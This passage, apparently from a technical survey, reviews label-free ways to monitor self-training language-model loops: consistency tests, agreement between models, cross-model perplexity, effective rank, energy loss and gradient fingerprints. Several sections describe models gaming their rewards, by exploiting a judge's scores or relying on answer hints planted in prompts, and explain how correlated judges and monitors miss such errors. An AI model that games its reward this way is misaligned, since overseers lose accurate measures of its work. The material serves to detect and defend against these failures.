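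Automatic filters can remove bad rewrites. *AEON* (2022) scored rewritten texts for meaning and naturalness and discarded those that scored poorly. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) required the original and the rewrite to imply each other and rejected rewrites that were much less fluent. In one test, they deleted the most influential word from film reviews. A small classifier changed its verdict on 17.57% of the reviews, but only 1.71% remained after filtering. Many of the changed verdicts were probably not errors, because deleting a word like "superb" can change a review's meaning.

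However, the fall to 1.71% overstates the problem, because the meaning filter removes many good tests along with the bad ones. People judged that 94.7% of the texts it accepted had kept their original label, but by the study's counts, about 60% of the texts it rejected had kept theirs too.

Formal logic provides cleaner transformations. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, rewrite the logical form of a problem and then translate it back into English. For example, "all birds can fly" becomes "anything that cannot fly is not a bird". A synonym-based test might instead replace "car" with "vehicle", which can break an inference because not every four-wheeled vehicle is a car. The team tested six models, including GPT-5.2, on 3,091 pairs and found them particularly sensitive to renamed symbols and reworded conclusions. Their audit of sampled reports suggested few false alarms. A companion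 paper on the software, also called *LGMT* (2026), adds a solver that checks every logical rewrite, so the main remaining risk is an error in the translation back to English.

### Semantic entropy and repeated errors

The simplest consistency test is to ask the model the same question again. For free-form answers, researchers use semantic entropy, usually grouping two answers together if each implies the other. They treat high values as a sign of likely errors. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal states, which takes less computation.

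This approach can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer by default and in 15 further samples. On errors that varied between samples, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. On self-consistent errors, its AUROC was only 0.36 to 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC can fall below chance because a repeated error has almost no entropy, while some right answers vary between samples.

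Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. A majority-vote loop tends to turn inconsistent errors into self-consistent ones, so semantic entropy gets worse at finding errors as training continues. A required-change test is more likely to catch some repeated errors, because it changes the question so that the memorised answer no longer applies.

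### Tracking violations by round

Cho and colleagues suggest rerunning metamorphic tests after every change to a model and checking whether the failure rate has risen significantly. They tested fixed models, so it is unknown how early such a rise would appear in a self-training loop. The method suits an *anchor set*, a fixed set of inputs that is never used in training and is used to measure every checkpoint.

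1. Before training, choose a few hundred prompts and write the follow-ups. Include invariance tests and required-change tests that add a fixed amount. Add coherence or inverse checks where the task allows them.
2. Check that each relation really holds. Programs can generate many of the numerical changes, but people should read the paraphrases. Then freeze the wording. An inverse check depends on the model's answer, so for that one freeze the template.
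3. At every checkpoint, sample several answers to each version and keep the most common one. Use the same sampling settings each time.
4. Count unreadable answers separately. In *MatheMagic*, the smallest model fell back on ordinary arithmetic most often at exactly the point where it made the fewest formatting errors, so a change in formatting can look like a change in reasoning.
5. Compare each checkpoint with the starting model on the same pairs, separately for each relation.

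Suppose 72 of 400 pairs fail at the start and 96 fail after five rounds, so the violation rate rises from 18% to 24%. If 44 pairs have newly failed and 20 have newly passed, the net change is 24. With no real change, new failures and new passes would be equally likely, and the standard error of their difference would be about $\sqrt{44+20}=8$. The rise is therefore three standard errors. Comparing the two percentages as if they came from different prompts would give only about two standard errors.

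Using the same pairs at both checkpoints also reduces the effect of faulty transformations, because a bad follow-up that fails at both is counted in neither the 44 nor the 20.

If invariance violations fall while required-change violations rise, the answers are probably depending less on the prompts, as in the fixed-answer collapse. A rise in violations of a single relation is harder to interpret, because improvement can also cause it. For example, a model that gives the same wrong answer to both versions of a prompt passes an invariance test, but fails it after learning to solve only one version. People should therefore check the answers in a sample of the newly failed pairs before rolling back the model. If violations fall for every relation, the model may have improved or its errors may have become more consistent, and people can only determine which by checking answers.

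## Disagreement with independent models

Consistency tests miss errors when a model applies the same misconception to every version of a question. A second model without that misconception would give a different answer, and the disagreement would reveal an error. Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct if they often make the same mistakes.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

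Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and both are wrong on a share $e_{12}$ of the questions. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$a_{12}=1-e_1-e_2+2e_{12}.$$

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, use this formula to estimate error rates without labels, from how often the models agree. One equation can't determine three unknowns, so they need further assumptions. If the errors are independent, $e_{12}=e_1e_2$. If the two error rates also both equal $e$, the models disagree on a share $2e(1-e)$ of the questions, which leaves only $e$ to solve for.

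For example, let each model be wrong on 20% of items. With independent errors, both are wrong on 4% and they disagree on 32%. An observer who solves $2e(1-e)=0.32$ gets the correct error rate. If the errors instead have a correlation $\rho$, the disagreement rate is

$$d=2e(1-e)(1-\rho).$$

With $\rho=0.5$, both models are wrong on 12% of items and disagree on only 16%. An observer who assumes independence solves $2e(1-e)=0.16$ and gets an error rate of about 9%, less than half the true rate.

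Whether or not the models are independent, their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate, as with violations in a metamorphic test. Here, that gives a lower bound of 8%. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) gives the part this bound leaves out, which is the rate at which both models are wrong.

With three models, the error rates no longer have to be equal. Under independence, $2a_{ij}-1=(1-2e_i)(1-2e_j)$ for every pair, and therefore

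$$1-2e_1=\sqrt{\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}}.$$

If the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, the error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%, provided each model beats chance. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) extends the idea to larger groups of models. If the models are independent, the covariances between their predictions have a similar product structure, and the paper's method fits all the covariances together.

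Platanios, Blum and Mitchell tested their method on NELL, a system that learns from web pages to sort noun phrases into categories such as fish or river. Its classifiers use different evidence, such as the spelling of a phrase or the verbs near it, and NELL's developers had tried to make the classifiers' errors independent. The classifiers still erred together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On average, the joint error rate differed from the rate predicted under independence by about eight times the predicted rate. The three-model formula's estimates of the error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some were impossible values.

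A second version of the method allows dependent errors. Many combinations of error rates fit the observed agreement, and the method picks the one with the least dependence. With four classifiers, the average amount by which its estimates were off on NELL fell to 0.5 points. On a task with brain scans, it was 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 with four. In a later paper with the same main title, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) added logical rules, for example that nothing can belong to two mutually exclusive categories. Their estimates came within a few per cent of the true values on four datasets.

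Choosing the solution with the least dependence can still greatly underestimate error rates. If three models each err on 20% of yes-or-no questions, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.5, each pair agrees on 84% of questions. Three independent models that each err on 9% of questions have the same pairwise agreement. Both versions of the method estimate a 9% error rate in either case, because the agreement rates are consistent with fully independent models.

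### How often language models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on about 14,000 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 13% and 33%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so the extra agreement doesn't prove that shared training is the cause. Whatever the cause, an observer without labels can't detect these shared errors by looking for disagreement between the models.

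Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even across companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them. Models from different developers may therefore not provide independent evidence.

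Accurate models agree often just by being right, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this. Their measure of similarity has the form

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Two models that err on 20% of yes-or-no questions and disagree on 16% have $\kappa=(0.84-0.68)/(1-0.68)=0.5$. The full version uses the probabilities that the models give to each option instead of only their top answers. Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even though the comparison included only pairs from different developers. The measure itself is not a label-free signal, because $c_{\text{exp}}$ depends on the models' accuracies.

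Newer models show a similar pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested language models as judges that pick the better of two responses, on pairs with known answers. Leading models from different providers had a mean error correlation of 0.42, and Gemini models, which all come from Google, had 0.40. Adjusting for the difficulty of the items barely changed the correlation between leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, with a mean correlation of 0.56. The researchers convert the mean correlation $\bar\rho$ of $n$ judges into an effective number of judges,

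$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho},$$

which is 1.4 for these three. This number describes how much the average of the votes varies. It doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

The errors of a leading model and a small open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07. This is partly because their error rates differ, with the leading models wrong on 11% of items on average and the small ones on 34%. At those rates, the correlation can't exceed 0.49 even if the small model repeats every mistake of the leading one. At 0.07, the small model is still wrong on about 43% of the items that the leading model gets wrong.

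### Mistakes that every model makes

The models' error rates and pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models are wrong together. The table shows three invented panels of three models, each answering 100 yes-or-no questions.

| Panel | Each pair disagrees on | All three agree on | Each model is wrong on | All three are wrong on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent errors | 16 | 76 | 8.8 | 0.07 |
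| Errors shared mostly by two models at a time | 16 | 76 | 20 | 4 |
| Errors shared by all three or by none | 16 | 76 | 20 | 12 |

Without labels, an observer can count only disagreements and unanimous answers, and those counts are the same for every panel. The two panels with a 20% error rate also have the same pairwise correlation, 0.5, yet unanimous answers are wrong about 5% of the time in one and 16% in the other. A lone dissenter is always right in the panel where two models share the errors, and always wrong in the panel where all three share them. So an observer can't safely assume that a lone dissenter is wrong.

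In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proved that pairwise correlation can't determine how often all the models in a panel of three or more are wrong. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a mistake shared by all the models. Still, adding more models doesn't drive shared failures to zero.

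The measured correlation among judges can fall while the panel gets worse. In a simulation, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on up to 20% of the pairs to imitate a subgroup of judges failing together. The majority vote was then wrong more often, but the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

Judges that give grades have the same weakness. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part $c$ that all $J$ judges share and a part $u_j$ of its own. If these parts are independent and the judges are equally noisy,

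$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean error})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J},\qquad \mathbb E[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u_j).$$

Disagreement between judges does not measure the errors they share. If every judge scores long answers one point too high, the grades are the same as accurate grades would be if long answers really were one point better.

Selection makes this worse, because a loop that samples $K$ answers and keeps the one with the highest average grade favours answers that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab's upper bound on the expected overstatement grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log K}$. This selection effect helps explain why averaging four judges didn't prevent the collapse in Rentschler and Roberts's experiments, and is a reason to keep a model used for monitoring out of the reward.

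### Cross-model perplexity and entropy

Comparing answers requires the second model to solve every problem itself. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose something cheaper. The model under test writes an answer $y$ to a question $x$. A second model, the verifier, processes the question and the answer in a single pass, without writing anything, and computes the probability $p_v$ of each of the $T$ tokens in the answer. *Cross-model perplexity* is

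$$\mathrm{CMP}=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big).$$

If the verifier gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the answer's perplexity is about 1.2. If it gives them 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10, which suggests an error. *Cross-model entropy* averages the verifier's token entropy over the same positions. It measures how spread out the verifier's next-token probabilities were, regardless of which token the answer contained.

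Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on MMLU, GSM8K and TriviaQA. On MMLU, cross-model perplexity separated right from wrong answers with a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the answering model's token entropy. The difference was largest where a model was confidently wrong. When Qwen2.5-7B verified OLMo-7B's answers, OLMo's entropy scored 0.50, which is no better than chance, and cross-model perplexity scored 0.90.

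The results were weaker on other benchmarks. On GSM8K, both cross-model measures scored 0.62, against 0.58 for the model's own entropy. On TriviaQA without supporting text, the model's own entropy did better than both cross-model measures.

The method fails when the verifier lacks the same knowledge as the model it checks. With Qwen2.5-7B checking Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, cross-model perplexity scored 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85. Correct answers in unusual wording can also have high perplexity. In every pair, the verifier was at least as accurate as the model it checked, so the experiments don't show how well a less accurate verifier would work.

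Comparing answers directly worked much better on mathematics. When the verifier solved the GSM8K problems itself and the researchers checked whether the two answers matched, the AUROC was 0.90. Cross-model perplexity may have done worse because it scores the final number after the verifier has processed the reasoning, and flawed reasoning can make a wrong number probable.

These experiments used fixed models. In a self-training loop, training changes how a model writes, so perplexity can rise because the wording has become unusual, or fall because the answers contain more repetition, with no change in accuracy. Scoring only the tokens of the final answer reduces this problem. On GSM8K, Gorbett and Jana used cross-model perplexity to decide which questions to pass to a stronger model, and scoring only the final answer lowered their score for those decisions only slightly, from 0.682 to 0.665.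 On a fixed anchor set, however, the second model has to solve each problem only once, and developers can store its answers. Comparing answers then takes little compute, and it is a better choice than perplexity for problems with a definite final answer.

### Choosing reference models for a loop

Monitoring a loop this way requires one or more reference models to compare with every checkpoint. As with consistency tests, the loop shouldn't train on the signal, so the reference models should supply no rewards, pseudo-labels or training text. Their versions and sampling settings must also stay fixed. Providers can change the model behind a web service, which is another reason to store the reference models' answers.

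The reference model should have a different base model from the trained one. Models fine-tuned from the same base inherit its gaps and misconceptions, and later training may leave many of them in place. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model, changing only the random seed. The two judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second judge raised the panel's effective number of judges by only 0.11.

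A reference model from the same family as the model it checks can also mark too many answers correct. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B grade free-text answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 41% and Llama-3.1-70B on 51%.

Distillation, in which developers train one model on text written by another, can undermine a comparison between models with different bases. The student learns the teacher's mistakes too, so a reference and a trained model that learned from the same teacher may agree on wrong answers. Developers don't always disclose where their training data came from, so the safest course is to measure the overlap in errors on labelled questions before the loop starts. This doesn't take many questions. If two models each err on 20% of 400 yes-or-no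 questions, the expected number of joint errors is about 16 if their errors are independent and 48 if the correlation is 0.5.

Low correlation alone doesn't make a model a good reference. Based on the average figures for a small judge and a leading judge in Hossain and colleagues' study, more than four in five disagreements between them come from the small judge's mistakes. How strong a reference must be seems to depend on the task. In Gorbett and Jana's experiments on MMLU, a verifier's advantage in accuracy had no clear relation to how well it found errors, and models of the same size from different families worked well. On TriviaQA, more accurate verifiers were better at finding errors.

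Comparing the trained model with an ancestor, such as the starting checkpoint, shows how much its answers have changed. The two share most of their training, so agreement between them is very weak evidence that an answer is right. If their most common answers differ on 3% of the anchor questions, the accuracy of those answers can't have moved by more than 3 points on that set, but the comparison doesn't show whether it rose or fell. In He and colleagues' single-problem runs, for example, a comparison with the starting model would have detected all three changed answers without showing which two were improvements.

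### When the trained model overtakes the reference

A model can become more accurate than the reference model, and even than a model that supplies its labels. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already learned the task. On average, the larger models improved from 75.1% to 82.5% accuracy, compared with 79.2% for the smaller ones.

Agreement with the reference then becomes a misleading score. Rearranging the agreement formula for a trained model $f$ and a reference $h$ gives

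$$\text{accuracy of }f=a_{fh}+e_h-2e_{fh}.$$

*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) derives the same relation for an ensemble of references. Agreement equals accuracy only if the trained model shares exactly half of the reference's errors. A perfect model shares none of them, so it would agree with an 80% accurate reference only 80% of the time. Kim and colleagues saw this bias when they used one model's answers as the answer key, which overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than that model and underestimated the accuracy of better ones.

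Suppose the trained model and the reference answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. At the start, both are right on 600, both are wrong on 200, and each is right on 100 that the other gets wrong. Then 60 of the trained model's answers change.

| The 60 changed answers | Disagreement | Accuracy of the trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Become right where both models were wrong | 20% → 26% | 70% → 76% |
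| Become wrong where both models were right | 20% → 26% | 70% → 64% |
| Become right where only the reference was right | 20% → 14% | 70% → 76% |
| Become wrong where only the trained model was right | 20% → 14% | 70% → 64% |

Disagreement can rise because the trained model is becoming more accurate than the reference or because it is getting worse. It can fall because the model is catching up or because it is adopting the reference's mistakes. People can tell which by checking a sample of the changed answers, and a few dozen are enough if nearly all the changes are for the better or nearly all are for the worse.

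A more accurate reference narrows the range of possible accuracies for the trained model. If the reference has an error rate $e_h$ on the same questions and the two models disagree on a share $d$ of them, the trained model's accuracy must lie between $1-d-e_h$ and $1-d+e_h$. This holds however the two models' errors correlate and however many possible answers each question has. With 26% disagreement and a reference that errs on 5% of questions, the range is 69% to 79%. With a reference that errs on 30%, it is 44% to 100%. Estimating $e_h$ takes some human labels, but the reference doesn't change, so one estimate is enough for every round as long as the questions stay the same. Finding an accurate reference is harder, since many developers use self-training on tasks where no existing model is that accurate.

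## Changes inside the network

If no accurate reference model exists, developers can look for signs of degradation inside the trained model. Anyone with the weights can record the network's intermediate activations and compare them from round to round.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and revises the list in each layer. Researchers call these lists *hidden states* or *activations*. The last layer's hidden state at the end of a prompt determines the probabilities for the next token. To monitor a loop, developers can run every checkpoint on the same anchor set and store one hidden state per prompt. The prompts never change, so any change in the hidden states comes from changes in the weights.

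### Effective rank

Put the stored hidden states in a matrix, with one row per prompt. The matrix's singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ measure how far the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. *Effective rank* is a smooth count of the directions that the rows really use:

$$p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j},\qquad \text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

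Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while values of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. In the second case, almost all the hidden states lie along one line, so they contain little information that distinguishes one prompt from another. A large component that all prompts share can also produce a low effective rank, so some researchers subtract the average hidden state before computing it.

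Other studies use the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values once the average is subtracted. Squaring the four values in the second example lowers the effective rank from 1.2 to 1.003, so results from studies that calculate it differently are not comparable.

### Image models and game-playing agents

In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) used effective rank to choose between image models trained without labels. Across 110 models, a high rank was necessary for good accuracy on later tasks but did not guarantee it. They advise using the measure only to compare runs of the same training method.

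In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) found a link between rank and collapse in reinforcement learning. They trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots, and measured rank as the number of directions needed to reproduce 99% of the variation in the last hidden layer. Rank fell in five of six games and seven of eight robot set-ups. Performance eventually collapsed as well in three of the games and three of the four robot tasks.

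In a collapsed agent, the output of nearly every neuron in that layer stayed the same whatever the agent saw. Its action probabilities had high entropy but were identical in every situation. The agent resembles the model in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment that wrote near-random text and then answered 1 to every problem. A falling rank might be an early sign of such a collapse in a language model too.

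There is some evidence that the fall in rank contributes to the collapse. When Moalla and colleagues penalised changes in the hidden layers, rank stayed higher and the collapse disappeared in two games. But they could not clearly distinguish a low rank that helps an agent generalise from one that is too low. On Atari, problems seemed to start when rank fell to single digits. Their networks were also small and were not transformers, which language models use.

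### Effective rank in language models

In language models, effective rank both rises and falls during healthy training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements at many checkpoints of two model families. During pretraining, effective rank first dropped sharply, then grew two- to threefold, then dropped again. The models improved markedly on factual questions during the second drop.

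Li and colleagues also followed an 8-billion-parameter model through three stages of post-training. Rank rose during training on example answers and on preferences between answers, then fell during reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than its starting point on pass@16 on a set of contest problems, but lower on pass@256. The fall in rank therefore accompanied both a gain in pass@16 and a loss of rare skills, and the evidence is only a correlation. Measuring rank takes about 10,000 samples per checkpoint, far more than the few hundred prompts suited to a consistency test.

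A large fall in effective rank can mark real damage. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a language model on time series (sequences of measurements). Its effective rank on text fell from about 165 to about 25 as its predictions of text got worse. On time series, the rank fell only moderately. So an anchor set can reveal this kind of forgetting only if it includes inputs that test the ability the model is losing. A loop that trains on mathematics also needs anchor prompts from other subjects.

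Effective rank can also rise as a model gets worse. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) examined 13 training runs in which an image model got worse, meaning that simple predictors could extract less information from its hidden states. Effective rank rose in all 13, so an alarm for falling rank would have missed them all. After subtracting the average, it rose in 11.

Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, suggest this is because effective rank counts every direction with a lot of variation, including those that carry no useful information. They expect it to detect a collapse reliably but not to measure quality. In their tests on 260 image models, the reliability of every label-free measure depended on the model's architecture and training.

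The rank of the weights can miss changes in a model's behavior, although measuring it would take less compute than measuring the rank of the hidden states, because it needs no prompts. *GRRR* (2026) found that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning leave the singular values of the weight matrices almost unchanged, even when the resulting models behave differently. Training mostly changes the singular vectors, which do not affect the rank.

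### Energy loss

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, looked for signs that a model was exploiting its judge. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on scores from a second model that has learned people's preferences. Their measure compares the hidden state entering a layer, $h^{\text{in}}$, with the one leaving it, $h^{\text{out}}$:

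$$\Delta E=\|h^{\text{in}}\|_1-\|h^{\text{out}}\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. If a layer turns $(3,-2,1)$ into $(1,-1,0.5)$, the *energy loss* is $6-2.5=3.5$. They computed it in the final layer and averaged it over the tokens of each response.

Energy loss rose gradually throughout training in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It rose most on responses that GPT-4 labelled as exploiting the reward, for example by being redundant or overly cautious. People agreed with more than 95% of those labels. But energy loss also rose on normal responses, so a rise alone does not show that a model is exploiting the reward, and the study gives no general threshold for when a rise is excessive.

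The theoretical explanation is weaker than the measurements. Miao and colleagues prove an upper bound on the mutual information between the prompt $X$ and the response $Y$. Their bound contains an offset that, by its definition, is minus the average energy loss. Substituting this in gives

$$I(X;Y)\le\frac{1}{2s^2}\,\mathbb E\big[(\Delta E-\mathbb E[\Delta E])^2\big]+\log\sqrt{2\pi s^2},$$

with $s$ a positive constant. The expectation on the right is the variance of energy loss across prompts. If training raises energy loss by the same amount on every prompt, the bound does not move, so it cannot explain why a higher average should make responses less relevant.

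They also measured a response's relevance directly, by how much easier the response is to predict when the prompt is present. Responses with excessive energy loss scored lower. This measure is easier to interpret than energy loss, and a developer could use it on its own.

Adding a reward penalty for changes in energy loss reduced the exploitation. Llama3-8B trained with the penalty beat the ordinarily trained version in 68% of GPT-4's comparisons on one dataset and lost in 12%. A loop that uses the penalty can't also rely on energy loss as an independent warning.

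### The Silent Collapse study

*Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) makes the boldest claim for internal signals. It covers loops in which a model learns to imitate its predecessor's text, with no reward. Zhang trained a small language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, then trained each new generation partly on generated text. The planned share of generated text rose from zero to 100% by generation 4.

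At each generation $g$, Zhang measured two quantities on 2,000 fixed prompts. *Anchor entropy*, $H_g$, is the average uncertainty of the model's predictions on those prompts. *Representation drift* measures how far the hidden states have moved since the previous generation:

$$d_g=\frac{\lVert\mathbf z_g-\mathbf z_{g-1}\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf z_{g-1}\rVert^2+\epsilon},\qquad S_g=\frac{d_g+d_{g-1}+\dots+d_{g-W+1}}{W}.$$

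Here $\mathbf z_g$ is the average hidden state over the anchor prompts, taken from the second-to-last layer. The drift in one generation is $d_g$, and $S_g$ is its average over the last $W$ generations. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If $\mathbf z$ moves from $(3,4)$ to $(3,4.5)$, the drift for that generation is $0.25/25=0.01$. Zhang treats *shrinking* drift as the warning.

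Averaging hidden states over the prompts before computing drift hides some changes. If every prompt's hidden state moved to the common average, the hidden states would no longer distinguish the prompts, but $\mathbf z$ would not change and the drift would be zero. Effective rank would fall to 1. Developers should therefore compute drift for each prompt and then average the results.

The alarm goes off when anchor entropy falls below half its starting value, with drift as a back-up when entropy is ambiguous. Zhang counts a collapse as visible when the model's perplexity on held-out text exceeds five times its lowest value so far and never recovers. The alarm came before the visible collapse in all five runs, with a median lead of two generations. The median was generation 4 for the alarm and generation 6 for the visible collapse.

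This lead may be less useful in practice than it looks. Perplexity five times its best value is an extreme threshold, and a developer who watched perplexity would have stepped in much earlier. Generation 4 was also the first trained on generated text alone, so a developer already had reason to be wary.

Zhang repeated the experiment with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. Each cell below gives anchor entropy, then perplexity. Lower perplexity is better. Half the starting anchor entropy is 1.74.

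| Generation | No intervention | 10% human text | Regulated by entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.48 / 30.9 | 3.48 / 30.9 | 3.48 / 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 / 23.0 | 1.69 / 32.9 | 2.80 / 23.4 |
| 3 | 2.12 / 25.2 | 1.71 / 34.0 | 2.63 / 21.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 / 50.1 | 1.79 / 33.8 | 2.51 / 21.5 |
| 10 | 0.78 / 208.0 | 2.21 / 29.7 | 2.46 / 21.0 |

Without intervention, entropy fell while perplexity was still improving, but it crossed the threshold only in generation 4, when perplexity had already doubled from its low. The run with 10% human text crossed the threshold in generation 2 but never collapsed, although its perplexity worsened somewhat for a while. An entropy of about 2.63 occurred both in the run that was about to fail and in the regulated run, which stayed healthy for all ten generations.

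A threshold relative to the starting entropy also needs a reliable baseline. If the first checkpoint comes from a model that has already narrowed, half its entropy is too low a threshold. In reinforcement learning, entropy can fall well below half its starting value without harm. In Xu and colleagues' run on true answers, it fell from 0.25 to almost zero, so this rule would have stopped the run early.

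### Recovering a collapsed model

Zhang also tested whether later checkpoints are harder to repair. He fine-tuned four checkpoints from one run on generated text mixed with a little human text. The table shows the perplexity after fine-tuning.

| Starting checkpoint | 0.5% human text, 400 steps | 2%, 800 steps | 10%, 1,600 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generation 2 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 41.4 |
| Generation 4 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 36.9 |
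| Generation 6 | 92.0 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| Generation 8 | 123.9 | 61.3 | 38.8 |

With the smallest budget, generation 8 ended at about twice the perplexity of generation 2. The later checkpoints needed more human text and more training to reach the same level, which is a good reason to roll back early.

The evidence for a hidden phase is weaker. Zhang argues that recovery gets harder before the collapse becomes visible, yet generation 4 recovered better than generation 2 under every budget. Recovery became harder only at generation 6, the median generation of visible collapse. The results also come from a single run, and the share of human text and the number of steps rose together, so their effects cannot be separated.

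Zhang's proposed remedy lowers the share of generated text as anchor entropy falls. It prevented collapse in all five runs, with a final perplexity of 11.9. The controls also prevented collapse, with a perplexity of 11.6 when the remedy's schedule was randomly shuffled and 10.9 when the share was held at 27%, the remedy's average. Training on less generated text was enough, and adjusting the amount according to entropy added no measurable benefit. Zhang replies that nobody would know the right constant in advance and that adjustment should help when conditions change, but the study does not test changing conditions.

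In an experiment closer to a self-training loop with pseudo-labels, an image classifier learned from its own sharpened labels for 25 generations, and entropy fell before accuracy did. But sharpening is designed to make predictions more certain, so entropy would probably have fallen with correct labels too. All the evidence comes from one author and from models far smaller than those in current use.

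### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, examine single responses instead of whole checkpoints. They ask how the weights would have to change to make a given response more likely. Their hypothesis is that this direction differs between a response that solves the problem and one that exploits a loophole, even when the written reasoning looks equally plausible. The method has five steps:

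1. Pick the five layers that change the hidden states most.
2. Attach a small set of extra trainable weights to each.
3. Compute the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to those extra weights.
4. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a fixed random projection and scale it to length 1. The result is the response's *fingerprint*.
5. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters, and judge the 16 responses nearest the centre of each to decide which cluster contains the exploits.

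For mathematics and programming problems, the researchers hid the correct answer or a similar hint in the prompt, then swapped in a wrong hint. If the model was right only with the correct hint, they counted the response as an exploit. For multiple-choice logic questions, they counted a right answer as an exploit if GPT-5 judged the reasoning faulty.

The researchers report an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged responses that are exploits with the share of exploits that are flagged. A perfect score is 1. The fingerprints scored about 0.8 on logic and programming, while a language model that read the reasoning scored about 0.4 on logic and 0.1 on programming.

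On mathematics, the score was 0.77 at step 5 and 0.67 at step 15, then dropped to 0.16 at step 20, when 92% of responses were exploits. Clustering the hidden states directly scored slightly lower early on, at 0.65, and fell to 0.20. The clustering method favours groups of similar size, so it fails when a model has fully collapsed and nearly every response belongs in one group.

The method computes fingerprints without labels but needs labels to name the clusters. In the programming task, the judge rated 94% to 100% of the sampled responses in the better cluster as genuine, while swapping the hints confirmed only 55% to 59% of that cluster. The judge still ranked the two clusters correctly. The method detects how a model reached its answer, so it does not show whether an honest attempt is correct. Wang, Pham and colleagues tested it on rewards from answer keys and test programs, so it is unknown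 how it would separate responses under majority voting.

### Convergence and collapse look alike

Hidden states also stop moving when training finishes normally. Most training schedules lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, towards the end. Halving the rate roughly halves how far the hidden states move. Drift is measured as the square of that distance, so it falls to about a quarter. Majority voting also slows the movement, because a problem stops changing the weights once all the answers sampled for it agree.

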